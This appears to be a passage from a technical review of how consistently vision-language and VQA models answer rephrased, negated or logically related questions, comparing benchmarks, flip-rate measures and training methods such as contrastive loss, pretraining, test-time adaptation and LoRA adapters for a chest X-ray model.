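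Training on both kinds of question raised the logical score by 18 points but slightly lowered the common-sense score. The best version with the teacher scored only 1.4 points higher than the original model on common-sense sets. If each of the 1,590 test images has one set, that is a gain of about 22 sets, which could easily be due to chance. These models had seen some common-sense questions in training, so the test was easier than one with an entirely new kind of question.

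Gokhale and colleagues found clearer evidence that learning carried over to more complex questions. They trained models on questions with at most one "not", "and" or "or", then tested them on questions with several. On VQA-Compose, LXMERT scored 84.0% on questions with one of these words and 62.0% on questions with several, while LOL scored 84.6% and 66.0%. Both models still did better than guessing on questions with several, but they lost most of their advantage over it.

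Two studies, one by Asai and Hajishirzi and one by Tascon-Morales and colleagues, tested their trained models only on the kinds of links between questions used in training. The best evidence that models learn more than the relations they are trained on is Ribeiro and colleagues' 5-point gain on GQA after training on their own implied questions, though only for one model. Training can teach a model a particular relation between questions, but none of these studies shows a large improvement across different relations.

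### How do newer models do?

*Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) tested vision-language models on 670 GQA questions about whether two things had the same colour or material, asking each question once with "same" and once with "different". A model contradicts itself if it answers yes to both or no to both, and this happened on 31.4% of the questions. The models answered both versions correctly on 53.0%, and on the remaining 15.6% their answers were consistent but both wrong.

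The researchers then had the models describe the two things without seeing the question, and a fixed rule compared the descriptions. Contradictions fell to 3.4%, though a fall was almost guaranteed because both versions of the question used the same descriptions. The share with both answers right rose to 82.8%, which is more informative because it suggests that the models often saw the colours or materials correctly but failed to use them when answering directly. The share with both answers wrong hardly changed, at 13.8%.

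Consistency also depends on how the questions are related. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about spaces they had to explore for themselves. The larger open models and the commercial models almost never contradicted their own distance estimates when asked which of two distances was greater. But when the researchers swapped the viewpoint and the object being faced, which should have mirrored the correct answer, the commercial models gave incompatible answers 10% to 37% of the time. When the models followed an ideal route instead of exploring for themselves, the three strongest violated fewer than 2.5% of all the consistency constraints, so many of the contradictions probably came from not having seen enough of the space.

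Negation also remained difficult for more recent models. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 negated questions and found much lower accuracy than on the originals. As model size increased, accuracy first fell and then rose. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) used pairs of opposite questions about visual illusions. Claude models gave compatible answers 86% to 89% of the time, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, gave the same yes-or-no answer to both questions in 47% of pairs.

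## Do current vision-language models still change their answers when a question is rephrased?

Yes, but the measured rate of changed answers depends heavily on the test. Vision-language models are large pretrained models that take images and text as input and answer in text. In tests published between 2024 and 2026, rephrasing changed between 6% and about half of their answers. The studies count changes too differently for these rates to show which models are most consistent. In some tests, many answers changed but accuracy stayed nearly the same.

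### A newer model on the human rephrasings

VQA-Rephrasings, the 2019 dataset of human-written rephrasings, allows the most direct comparison with older models. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (2020) used it to test an earlier generation of models pretrained on images and text. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan et al., 2025) used it to test PaliGemma-3B, which Google released in 2024.

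PaliGemma was first tested zero-shot, meaning without any training on VQA questions. It was then fine-tuned on the training questions of VQA v2.0 using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. The model received images of 224 by 224 pixels, and its answers were scored with the standard VQA accuracy metric. The training details don't include the wording of the prompt.

Huang and colleagues list 162,020 questions, almost exactly the size of the whole dataset, so their score evidently covers both the originals and the rephrasings. To match this, the table shows a weighted average of Shah and colleagues' two scores for each 2019 model, with the rephrasings given three times the weight of the originals.

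| Model | VQA v2.0 validation set | VQA-Rephrasings, including originals | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD (2019) | 65.1% | 53.8% | 11.3 |
| Pythia (2019) | 65.8% | 56.7% | 9.1 |
| BAN (2019) | 66.0% | 58.1% | 7.9 |
| PaliGemma, zero-shot | 54.4% | 50.1% | 4.3 |
| PaliGemma, fine-tuned | 86.3% | 78.9% | 7.4 |

The fine-tuned PaliGemma scored 21 points higher than BAN on VQA-Rephrasings, but its gap was almost as large. Its accuracy drop from originals to rephrasings probably differs somewhat from this gap, because a quarter of the questions in the combined score are originals. If PaliGemma did as well on those originals as on the whole validation set, its drop was 9.9 points. But BAN and BUTD scored 1.1 and 3.5 points lower on the originals than on the whole set, and with a similar shortfall, PaliGemma's drop would be 5 to 8 points.

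The zero-shot model had a smaller gap, but it also had fewer right answers to lose. Its gap was 8% of its validation score, compared with 9% after fine-tuning and 12% for BAN, so it was only slightly steadier than the fine-tuned model.

Huang and colleagues report only accuracy, so PaliGemma's flip rate and consensus scores on this dataset remain unknown. Another of their results is hard to explain. When they trained all of the model's parameters on a tenth of the data, it scored 95.8% on the validation questions, 9.5 points higher than LoRA with all the data, but its average over six related datasets, including VQA-Rephrasings, was 14 points lower.

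### Why can a high score on this dataset be misleading?

The original questions and images in VQA-Rephrasings come from the validation set of VQA v2.0, so a model trained on VQA v2.0 has already learned the style of the questions and the short answers that are scored as correct. Fine-tuning raised PaliGemma's score on VQA-Rephrasings by 29 points, and some of that gain may come from learning these conventions.

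LLaVA-7B, another model in the study, is a more extreme case. It scored 3.3% on a sample of VQA v2.0 validation questions before fine-tuning and 72.5% afterwards. The low first score more likely came from answering in full sentences, which earn nothing when the scoring requires a match with a short answer, than from misunderstanding nearly every question.

Some models may also have been trained on the answers. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a common practice of choosing the training settings on the validation set, then retraining on the training and validation sets together before a benchmark's final test. A model prepared this way for VQA v2.0 has been trained on every original question in VQA-Rephrasings, with its image and answer, so it could get a rephrasing right by using the memorized answer to the original.

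Huang and colleagues largely avoided this problem. They trained only on the training questions, and Google had removed the images of its test datasets from PaliGemma's pretraining data. They did use the validation set to choose between training runs, but that helps a model far less than training on the answers. When a commercial model's training data is secret, outsiders can't rule out that it includes the questions.

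Training on particular wordings can also widen the gap between original and rephrased questions. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model, on its own failures. Over three training runs, it averaged 82.8% on pairs of validation questions in their original wording but 75.4% on the same pairs reworded. For questions about spatial relations, the figures were 92.9% and 76.8%.

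Before this training, rewording instead raised the model's score from 10.0% to 25.1%. This gain could reflect how the pairs were selected rather than generally easier wording. If the researchers chose pairs that the model had failed on, its score had little room to fall, and almost any change would turn some wrong answers into right ones.

Familiar data may also make answers look steadier. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024) tested BLIP, an earlier vision-language model, with up to five rephrasings per question and found that a large share of its answers on VQA v2.0 were highly consistent. The paper describes VQA v2.0 as "well-understood" and "in-distribution" for the model, which may not be true of a user's own photographs and questions.

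### Ten rephrasings of each question

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested models on newer datasets. In one example, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

Their main rephrasing test used NaturalBench, a dataset of 7,600 items with simple questions about ordinary photographs. Each question comes with two images that require different answers, so a model can't do well by ignoring the image. Each answer is yes, no, or the letter of an option.

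A language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote ten rephrasings of each question. Rosenfeld and colleagues then collected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to all eleven wordings, with random sampling turned off so that the same input always produced the same answer. They measured how much the answers varied using entropy:

H = −Σ pₐ ln pₐ

where pₐ is the share of the eleven answers that were a. If all eleven answers are the same, H is 0 and the question counts as stable. If ten are yes and one is no, H is 0.30. If six are yes and five are no, H is 0.69, close to the maximum for two possible answers.

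The model gave the same answer to all eleven wordings for 67% of the questions. Translation was slightly more disruptive: when Qwen3-8B translated the questions into eleven languages, with a request to answer in English, the model's answers stayed the same for only 61% of them.

The 33% is the share of questions whose answer changed on at least one of ten rephrasings. The chance that a single rephrasing changes the answer could be anywhere from 3.3%, if each unstable question had only one rephrasing that changed its answer, to 33%, if all ten did.

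Rosenfeld and colleagues don't report having people check the rephrasings. Qwen3-8B generated them from the text of each question alone, so it could have changed the meaning in ways that only the image would reveal to matter. Even a small share of bad rephrasings would affect this test, because one is enough to make a question look unstable. If 2% of the rephrasings changed the meaning, independently of each other, about 18% of the questions would have at least one.

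According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also often fail under harmless rephrasings. But the tables for those two models and for the other open models cover only changes to the image, such as shifting it by a few pixels, so the 67% applies only to Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Repeating a question and rephrasing it

A model can also change its answer when the wording stays the same, because many models choose their words partly at random. In *MM-R³*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) separated this effect from the effect of rephrasing by asking each question four times in the same wording and comparing the results with the answers to three rephrasings.

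The questions came from OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, and InfographicsVQA, which is about charts and posters. GPT-3.5 received each question with its correct answer and wrote three new questions that should have the same answer. People checked a sample of 300 rephrasings and judged 93% equivalent to the originals. A vision-language model, InternVL-26B, checked all 3,516 and accepted 88%.

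Some doubtful rephrasings remain. For example, one original question asks how many organisations do not plan to use social media when screening employees, but one rephrasing also includes organisations that don't currently use it, some of which might plan to start.

Chou and colleagues use four main measures:

- **Acc** is the share of responses that contain the annotated answer.
- **S_GT** is the average similarity between the responses and the annotated answer, calculated from sentence embeddings.
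- **Con** is the share of pairs of responses to the same question whose similarity is above 0.7.
- **S_C** is the average similarity of those pairs, without a threshold.

For example, one question asks what the vessels in a picture are made of, and the correct answer is copper. Some models answered "copper" to two rephrasings but "yes" to "Can you identify the material from which the vessels in the picture were made?" Two of the three answers were right, so Acc is 66.7%. Only one of the three pairs of answers agrees, so Con is 33.3%.

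The table gives both measures for the same wording repeated and for the rephrasings.

| Model | Con, same wording → rephrased | Acc, same wording → rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 100% → 48.2% | 30.3% → 25.1% |
| LLaVA | 100% → 48.5% | 40.0% → 31.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 58.6% → 36.7% | 40.1% → 30.4% |
| MoE-LLaVA | 81.8% → 45.3% | 34.5% → 28.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 93.3% → 55.3% | 52.1% → 36.3% |
| BLIP-3 | 80.0% → 47.7% | 32.7% → 30.9% |
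| Gemini | 86.8% → 58.3% | 47.5% → 39.4% |
| GPT-4V | 76.1% → 55.3% | 53.3% → 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% → 60.9% | 57.1% → 47.0% |

BLIP-2 and LLaVA gave the same output 100% of the time when the input was repeated, as expected, because they ran at temperature 0, which removes randomness. When the questions were rephrased, more than half of their pairs of answers disagreed.

The other models sometimes gave different answers even when the question stayed the same. GPT-4o did so in 14.6% of pairs, compared with 39.1% when the question was rephrased, so the second figure alone overstates the effect of rephrasing.

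Some of the difference could also come from rephrasings that changed the question's meaning. If 7% of rephrasings did, as the human check suggests, about 14% of pairs would include at least one. InternVL-26B's estimate of 12% would raise that share to 23%, close to GPT-4o's entire increase of 24.6 points. But not every change in meaning would change the answer, and neither share comes near the 52 points that BLIP-2 and LLaVA lost.

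With the threshold of 0.7, a one-word answer and a full sentence with the same meaning could count as different answers, while two different numbers could count as agreement because their embeddings are similar.

Accuracy did not reliably predict consistency. GPT-4V was the most accurate model on the rephrasings, 14 points ahead of Qwen-VL-Chat, but the two had the same consistency (Con) score. These models are now old, though researchers still use the benchmark. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) applied it to newer open models, including Qwen2-VL.

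### Eight ways to ask about a colour

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* used much simpler questions, about unusually coloured objects such as a blue banana. The baseline question was "What color is the banana?", and seven fixed templates rephrased it, for example as "Identify the color of the banana."

The researchers tested LLaVA-v1.5, LLaVA-Next and InternVL2 on 100 images each. They checked whether a model gave a higher score to the colour in the image (blue) or to the object's usual colour (yellow), and did not compare the models' written answers. The test therefore does not detect a switch to a third colour or a change in how the model phrases its answer.

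On average, a single rewording changed the result 6.1% of the time. All eight wordings agreed for 81.7% of the images, so at least one rewording changed the result for the other 18.3%, three times the average rate for a single rewording.

If each of the seven rewordings had independently changed the answer 6.1% of the time, about 36% of the images would have had at least one changed answer. The actual figure was half that because the changes were concentrated in certain images.

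Larger models weren't always more consistent. Qwen2-VL-72B agreed with its baseline 93% of the time, but InternVL2-26B only 80%. InternVL2-26B favoured the colour in the image only 55% to 57% of the time when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe", compared with more than 76% for the other wordings.

### Many changed answers, little change in accuracy

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tumour tissue. The models were SlideChat (designed for such slides), two general vision-language models (Qwen3-VL and InternVL3) and a text-only version of Qwen3.

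Paraphrasing changed the answers to between 8% and 23% of the questions, but for all four systems the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. Roughly as many answers must have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Even so, a clinician who got different answers to two phrasings of the same question about a slide would have good reason to distrust the system.

The researchers also changed the text around the question by rewriting the introductory sentence or adding a line that gave the model a persona. Combined with paraphrasing, these changes altered 25% of the answers. A single persona line also changed Qwen3-VL's accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

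SlideChat gave the most consistent answers overall, but this may be partly because it barely uses the slides. In a separate test, it answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it.

*OpenView* (2025) tested a stronger general model, GPT-5, on multiple-choice questions about what lies outside the frame of a picture. When another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rephrased every question, GPT-5's accuracy in choosing an answer fell only from 63.98% to 62.94%.

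This small overall change combines a 2.6-point fall on one type of question with a 0.5-point rise on the other. With these scores, GPT-5 could have switched between right and wrong on anywhere from 1% to 73% of the questions. The paper correctly concludes that performance changed little, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 kept its answers.

*RECAP* (2026) instead measures how much a model's accuracy varies across five versions of each question. GPT-4 wrote the versions and was told to keep the intent but make the wording as different as possible. The researchers checked a fifth of them by hand and replaced the roughly 8% that were ambiguous or changed the answer. If the unchecked versions were faulty at the same rate, about 6% of the final set would still be faulty. The measure also misses some changed answers, because a model could get half the questions right with every wording, but a different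 half each time, and its accuracy would not vary.

The newest commercial model in any of these tests is GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the tests don't show how often the leading models of 2026 change their answers about images. The closest evidence comes from tests on text. Yu and colleagues used rephrasings designed to cause errors, and after a single rewording, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 6% to 10% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

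### Why can't these flip rates be ranked?

The table shows how much the four main tests of changed answers differ.

| Study | Rephrasings per question | Written by | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | 10 | Qwen3-8B | Yes/no or a letter | At least one change on 33% of questions |
| Chou and colleagues | 3 | GPT-3.5 | Free text | 39% to 63% of pairs disagree |
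| Zhang and colleagues | A set of paraphrases | Not stated in the main text | A letter | 8% to 23% of answers change |
| *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* | 7 | Fixed templates | Preference between two colours | 6.1% per rewording; at least one change on 18.3% of images |

The measured rate of changed answers depends heavily on how changes are counted. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines two flip rates. The pair-level rate is the share of rephrasings whose answer differs from the answer to the original question. The question-level rate is the share of questions for which at least one rephrasing changes the answer. If one of a question's four rephrasings changes the answer, that question has a pair-level rate of 25% and a question-level rate of 100%.

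The question-level rate also rises with the number of rephrasings. In the earlier example of ten paraphrases that each had an independent 5% chance of flipping the answer, about 40% of questions had at least one flip. For n such rephrasings, the question-level rate is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The table shows how it grows while the pair-level rate stays the same.

| Rephrasings per question | Pair-level rate | Question-level rate |
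|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |

Real answer changes aren't independent, so this formula can't convert one rate into the other. With ten rephrasings and a pair-level rate of 5%, the question-level rate could range from 5%, if the same questions' answers changed every time, to 50%, if no question's answer changed more than once. Converting reliably requires knowing how many times each question's answer changed.

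Studies don't always make clear which rate they use. Zhang and colleagues report the share of items whose answer flips, but they don't say in the main text how many paraphrases they used or whether one changed answer is enough to count an item as flipped. For medical models, *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) describes the question-level rate as the dominant measure, while *PSF-Med* (2026) reports a rate per paraphrase. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), measures of robustness to rephrasing are not yet standardised.

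How often a model changes its answer also depends on the answer format. A model that guesses at random changes its answer on half of all question pairs if the options are yes and no, and on three quarters if there are four options. With free text, a model can give an almost unlimited number of different answers, and the result also depends on how the study decides whether two answers mean the same thing.

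Some rephrasings are harder than others. A template that turns "What color is the banana?" into "What is the color of the banana shown here?" changes the question less than a language model asked for ten new wordings. In *PSF-Med*, the kind of paraphrase affected the flip rate more than the choice between most of the models did.

The questions also differ in difficulty. NaturalBench uses questions chosen to be difficult for models, while naming a banana's colour is usually easy, though harder when the colour is unusual. A model tends to be less certain on difficult questions, so it is more likely to change its answer.

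Comparisons are therefore much more reliable between models in the same test, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4V on MM-R³. To compare results across studies, researchers would need to run the same models on the same rephrasings and publish every answer, so others could calculate both flip rates.

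## What other methods make models hold their answers across rephrasings?

Cycle consistency, in which a VQA model learns from questions that a second network generates, made models' answers somewhat more consistent across rephrasings. Researchers have since used rephrasings in training in other ways, started from pretrained models, or adjusted a model while it is in use. Every method raised scores on rephrased questions in its main test. The gains were smaller when researchers also tested a method on rephrasings or images from another source.

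### Contrastive training

Ordinary training treats a question and its rephrasing as two separate examples that happen to have the same answer. Kant and colleagues' method, ConClaT ("Contrast and Classify Training"), adds a contrastive loss, which depends on how close the model's internal representations of two examples are.

They generated rephrasings by back-translation with 88 pairs of translation models, which gave an average of 27 different rephrasings per question. They kept those whose sentence embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the original's, then chose at most three per question at random. This brought the training data to about 1.6 million questions. Nobody checked the rephrasings by hand, and some of the paper's examples are bad. "What is in the oven?" became "What is the meaning of the oven?", and "How many birds?" became "How much birds?"

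Just before choosing an answer, the model combines the image and question into one vector. The contrastive loss moves some of these vectors closer together and others further apart. The table shows the effect on "What are the men sitting on?", asked about a photograph where the answer is "bench".

| Compared with | Example | Effect on the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| A rephrasing, with the same image | What are these men sitting on? (bench) | Closer, with 20 times the weight |
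| Another question with the same answer | Any other question with the answer "bench" | Closer |
| Another question about the same image | What are the ranks of the military members? (low) | Further apart |
| A similar question about another image | What are men sitting on? (bed) | Further apart |
| An unrelated question with a different answer | Is there broccoli in the picture? (yes) | Further apart |

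The "bed" question has almost the same wording as the "bench" question, so the model can tell them apart only by using the image. This should make it less likely to answer from the wording alone.

For one question i, the loss is

L_i = −Σₚ αₚ ln [exp(sim(i, p) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(i, k) / τ)] / Σₚ αₚ

Here p runs over the questions in the batch that have the same answer as i, and k over all the other questions in the batch. The similarity, sim, is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the highest similarities dominate. The weight αₚ is 20 if p is a rephrasing of i and 1 if it isn't. (The published formula has p in place of k in the inner denominator, evidently a misprint.)

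Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains three other questions. The rephrasing has a similarity of 0.9 to the original, an unrelated question with the same answer has 0.5, and a question with a different answer has 0.7. Dividing each similarity by τ and taking the exponential gives 8,103, 148 and 1,097, which add up to 9,348. The rephrasing's share is 0.87, and −ln 0.87 is 0.14. The unrelated question's share is 0.016, and −ln 0.016 is 4.14. The loss is (20 × 0.14 + 4.14) / 21, or 0.33.

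Without the extra weight, the loss would be 2.14, nearly all of it from the unrelated question. Kant and colleagues added the weight because a batch often contains many questions with a common answer, such as "yes", but only one rephrasing of each question.

The contrastive loss arranges the vectors but doesn't teach the model which answer belongs to which vector. ConClaT therefore alternates, with three ordinary updates on answers for each contrastive update. Kant and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the two losses, all with the back-translated questions:

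| Training | CS(4) | Accuracy on VQA v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 52.36 | 66.31% |
| Alternating (ConClaT) | 53.99 | 66.98% |
| Both losses at once, equal weight | 53.63 | 66.23% |
| Both losses at once, 90% of the weight on the contrastive loss | 40.68 | 51.03% |
| Contrastive loss first, then answers | 49.20 | 64.21% |

Too much weight on the contrastive loss lowered both consensus and accuracy. Training with the two losses one after the other also did worse than training on answers only.

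### How much did contrastive training add?

ConClaT raised CS(4), the share of groups of four wordings in which the model answers all four correctly, by 1.63 points over an "improved baseline", the same model trained on the same back-translated questions without the contrastive loss. The gain therefore comes from the contrastive loss rather than the extra data, although normal variation between training runs could explain part of it, since Kant and colleagues report only one score per version.

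Much of the gain came from answering more questions correctly. CS(1), the share of single questions the model got right, also rose, from 67.58 to 68.62. The share of groups with both right and wrong answers, calculated from the four consensus scores, fell only from 27.5% to 26.3%.

ConClaT's CS(4) is 5.81 points higher than the best score with cycle consistency, but most of that difference comes from the model:

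| Model | CS(4) | Accuracy on VQA v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BAN with cycle consistency | 48.18 | 66.77% |
| Transformer, no rephrasings | 51.82 | 66.46% |
| Transformer with back-translated questions | 52.36 | 66.31% |
| Transformer with ConClaT | 53.99 | 66.98% |

The transformer scored 3.64 points higher than BAN before it was trained on any rephrasings. It encodes questions with a pretrained BERT and uses a different object detector.

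Kant and colleagues also trained the transformer on questions from Shah and colleagues' generator. With these questions, the contrastive loss raised CS(4) by only 0.46 points, to 52.31. Accuracy was 64.74%, lower than with no generated questions. The generator produced less than one usable rephrasing per question on average, while back-translation produced 2.89.

The evidence from a second model, Pythia, is unclear. In the text of the published version, Kant and colleagues report that ConClaT raised their rebuilt Pythia's CS(4) by 1.42 points, but the scores in their table differ by 5.76. The smaller gain is more plausible because the table's consensus scores for the retrained Pythia are identical to those of the transformer trained on both losses at once.

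### Pretraining

Jolly and Kapoor, in *Can Pre-training help VQA with Lexical Variations?*, tested whether pretraining could help a model cope with new wordings. They first replaced BUTD's recurrent question encoder with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that turns whole sentences into vectors. They then trained three versions of LXMERT, a transformer for images and text. One started from random weights, one started with BERT weights in its text encoder, and one was pretrained in every part except the final answer layer.

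| Model | Originals | Rephrasings | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 63.13% | 54.27% | 8.86 |
| BUTD with Sentence-BERT | 62.50% | 57.21% | 5.29 |
| LXMERT, no pretraining | 63.86% | 54.79% | 9.07 |
| LXMERT, text encoder from BERT | 64.86% | 58.21% | 6.65 |
| LXMERT, pretrained throughout | 73.61% | 66.27% | 7.34 |

The fully pretrained LXMERT had the best result of its time on VQA-Rephrasings, almost 10 points above BAN with cycle consistency. It still lost 7.34 points when people reworded the questions.

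Pretraining on text did the most to narrow the gap in accuracy between original and rephrased questions. It raised LXMERT's accuracy by 3.4 points on the rephrasings but only 1.0 on the originals. Pretraining the rest of the model then added 8 to 9 points on both, so the gap didn't shrink further. A transformer without pretraining was no more robust to rephrasing than BUTD, which suggests that the architecture alone doesn't help.

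To explain the benefit of Sentence-BERT, Jolly and Kapoor compared the vectors for each original question with those for its rephrasings. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 with Sentence-BERT and 0.60 with the recurrent network. This fits their explanation, but an encoder that placed all questions close together would also score high, so a fair comparison would also need both encoders' similarity scores for unrelated questions.

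Jolly and Kapoor used no VQA v2.0 validation data in their own training, but they don't say whether the LXMERT weights they downloaded had been pretrained on it. If so, the model had already seen the original questions in the test, and its 66.27% would overestimate its performance on new questions.

### Changing a few words at a time

People often change several things at once when they rephrase a question, so you can't tell which change caused an error. In *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead applied substitution rules from PPDB and WordNet to VQA v2.0 validation questions to create VQA P2, a set of 36,175 altered questions with three kinds of change. The table gives the accuracy drop for four models with ordinary training.

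| Change | Example | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | car → automobile | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| Phrase | participating in → taking part in | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| Opposite | open → closed | 10.1 to 12.1 |

Replacing a word with its opposite is supposed to switch the correct answer between yes and no, so the new question isn't a rephrasing. But sometimes the answer stays the same. One rule turns "full" into "empty", for example, and a half-full glass is neither, so the correct answer to both questions is no. Some of the large drop may come from such cases.

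Whitehead and colleagues trained models to work through a question and its rephrasing in the same way. They used neural module networks, which contain small networks for separate jobs, such as finding an object or describing it. A controller reads the question and gives each module a weight at each step. To answer "Which country's flag is displayed behind the TV?", the model should find the TV, look behind it and describe the flag. It should take the same steps if "is displayed" becomes "appears".

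The extra loss is

L_m = λ Σₜ |w(t) − w′(t)|

where w(t) and w′(t) are the module weights at step t for the original and the altered question, and λ is 1. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. The method also suits opposites, since a model has to find the buildings and judge their height whether the question is "Are the buildings tall?" or "Are the buildings short?" The model still has to reach different answers, which a loss on the answers alone could not express as agreement.

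The strongest model, XNM, went from answering both questions correctly in 68.8% of VQA P2 pairs to 74.4%. On VQA-Rephrasings, its consensus score rose by only 0.4 points and its accuracy on the rephrasings by 0.7. The same rules produced the training and test questions in VQA P2, whereas people also restructure sentences when they rephrase questions. Ribeiro and colleagues' retraining on implied questions had shown the same pattern.

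### Adjusting a model while it is in use

The methods so far change a model before anyone uses it. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the model for each question it receives, without any labelled answers. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers several rephrasings of the question.
2. A program groups answers with nearly the same spelling and takes the most common answer in the largest group as a provisional correct answer.
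3. The model's final layer goes through one to four training updates.
4. The model answers all the rephrasings again.

The updates reduce

L = α × L_agree + β × L_provisional

L_agree compares the model's word probabilities for each pair of rephrasings and is high when they differ. L_provisional is high when any rephrasing gives the provisional answer a low probability. The best results came with α at 0.5 and β at 1.

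Suppose a model answers "copper", "copper" and "yes" to three wordings of a question about what some vessels are made of. The provisional answer is "copper", and the updates make that answer more likely for the third wording too. If the model had answered "yes" twice and "copper" once, the same procedure would have made "yes" more likely for the wording it had answered correctly.

The researchers tested three open models on the rephrasing part of MM-R³. They measured agreement with the benchmark's Con score, the share of answer pairs that match.

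| Model | Agreement, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.6% → 79.1% | 36.2% → 39.6% |
| LLaVA-Next | 49.2% → 85.2% | 42.9% → 44.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.8% → 93.6% | 66.7% → 72.1% |

The rise in agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the method trains the model to agree on the same wordings that the test scores. In this version, it also uses the number of updates that makes the answers most alike. The accuracy gains of 2 to 5 points are more informative, because the method doesn't use the correct answers.

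A separate test on OK-VQA comes closer to measuring the effect on a new wording. The models adjusted to three rephrasings of a question and then answered the original, which they hadn't adjusted to. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 58.6% for Qwen2-VL and from 54.7% to 56.1% for LLaVA-Next, but fell from 55.1% to 54.0% for LLaVA-1.5. The paper doesn't report whether the answers to the original wording matched the answers to the rephrasings.

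Most of the benefit seems to come from the provisional answer. On an apparently smaller sample, LLaVA-Next's agreement was 52.3% without the method, 52.9% with L_agree alone, 85.6% with L_provisional alone and 90.2% with both.

For comparison, when Chou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on labelled data from their benchmark, its agreement reached only 63.8%, but its accuracy rose further, to 42.6%.

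Choi had language models do a similar check as part of their own reasoning. He fine-tuned them on multiple-choice questions without images, giving them each question together with a rephrasing. He instructed them to restate the question in their own words, write a paraphrase and verify that they would choose the same option for both. The models need no updates during use, but the check would not catch a mistake that a model makes on both versions.

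### Adapters for a medical model

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests MedGemma-4B, an open medical model, on yes/no questions about chest X-rays. In one case, the model strongly favoured yes when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but slightly favoured no when asked "Is pleural fluid present?"

The researchers trained LoRA adapters on 500 pairs of questions, adding 4.4 million parameters, about 0.1% of the model's total. At first, the researchers used only a consistency loss, which compares the probabilities of yes and no for the two wordings:

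L_consistency = ½ [KL(p, p′) + KL(p′, p)]

Here p and p′ are the probabilities for the original and the rephrased question. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, so its answers were perfectly consistent but its accuracy fell to chance.

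An example with two X-rays shows why this can happen. Suppose the first shows a collapsed lung and the second doesn't, so the correct answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" is yes for the first and no for the second. The table gives the probability of yes for the original question and its rephrasing.

| Model | First X-ray (correct: yes) | Second X-ray (correct: no) | L_consistency, total |
|---|---|---|---|
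| Before training | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.20 and 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Always yes | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0 |
| Correct and consistent | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0 |

At first, the model changes its answer on the second X-ray from no to yes when the question is rephrased. Both of the other models remove this flip and reduce the loss to zero, so the loss doesn't favor the correct one. Always saying yes is presumably also easier to learn, because it doesn't depend on the image or the question.

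The researchers fixed this by adding a term for accuracy:

L = L_consistency + λ × L_accuracy

L_accuracy = −ln p(y) − ln p′(y)

where y is the correct answer and λ is 1. For the model that always says yes, the accuracy term is only 0.02 on the first X-ray. On the second, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 for each wording, so the term is −2 × ln 0.01, or 9.21. The totals are now very different:

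| Model | L_consistency | L_accuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 1.76 | 2.38 |
| Always yes | 0 | 9.23 | 9.23 |
| Correct and consistent | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Always saying yes is now worse than not training at all, but every training pair needs a correct answer, which the consistency loss alone didn't require.

The other methods guard against collapse in different ways. ConClaT pushes apart the representations of questions with different answers and also trains on correct answers, as Shah and colleagues' cycle-consistency method does. The test-time method has no correct answers to train on, but it makes only a few updates for each question. When the number of updates was fixed, its overall score was highest at two updates and fell with more.

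### Did the improvement carry over to other X-rays?

The researchers tested the adapters on questions from MIMIC-CXR, the collection they had used for training, and on PadChest, a Spanish collection with different patients and imaging methods. The margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of yes and no, so a smaller change in margin means rewording affects the model's confidence less.

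| | MIMIC-CXR (158 questions) | PadChest (250 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 14.6% → 4.4% | 13.6% → 7.8% |
| Average change in margin | 1.63 → 0.33 | 1.08 → 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 84.2% → 82.3% | 66.4% → 69.4% |

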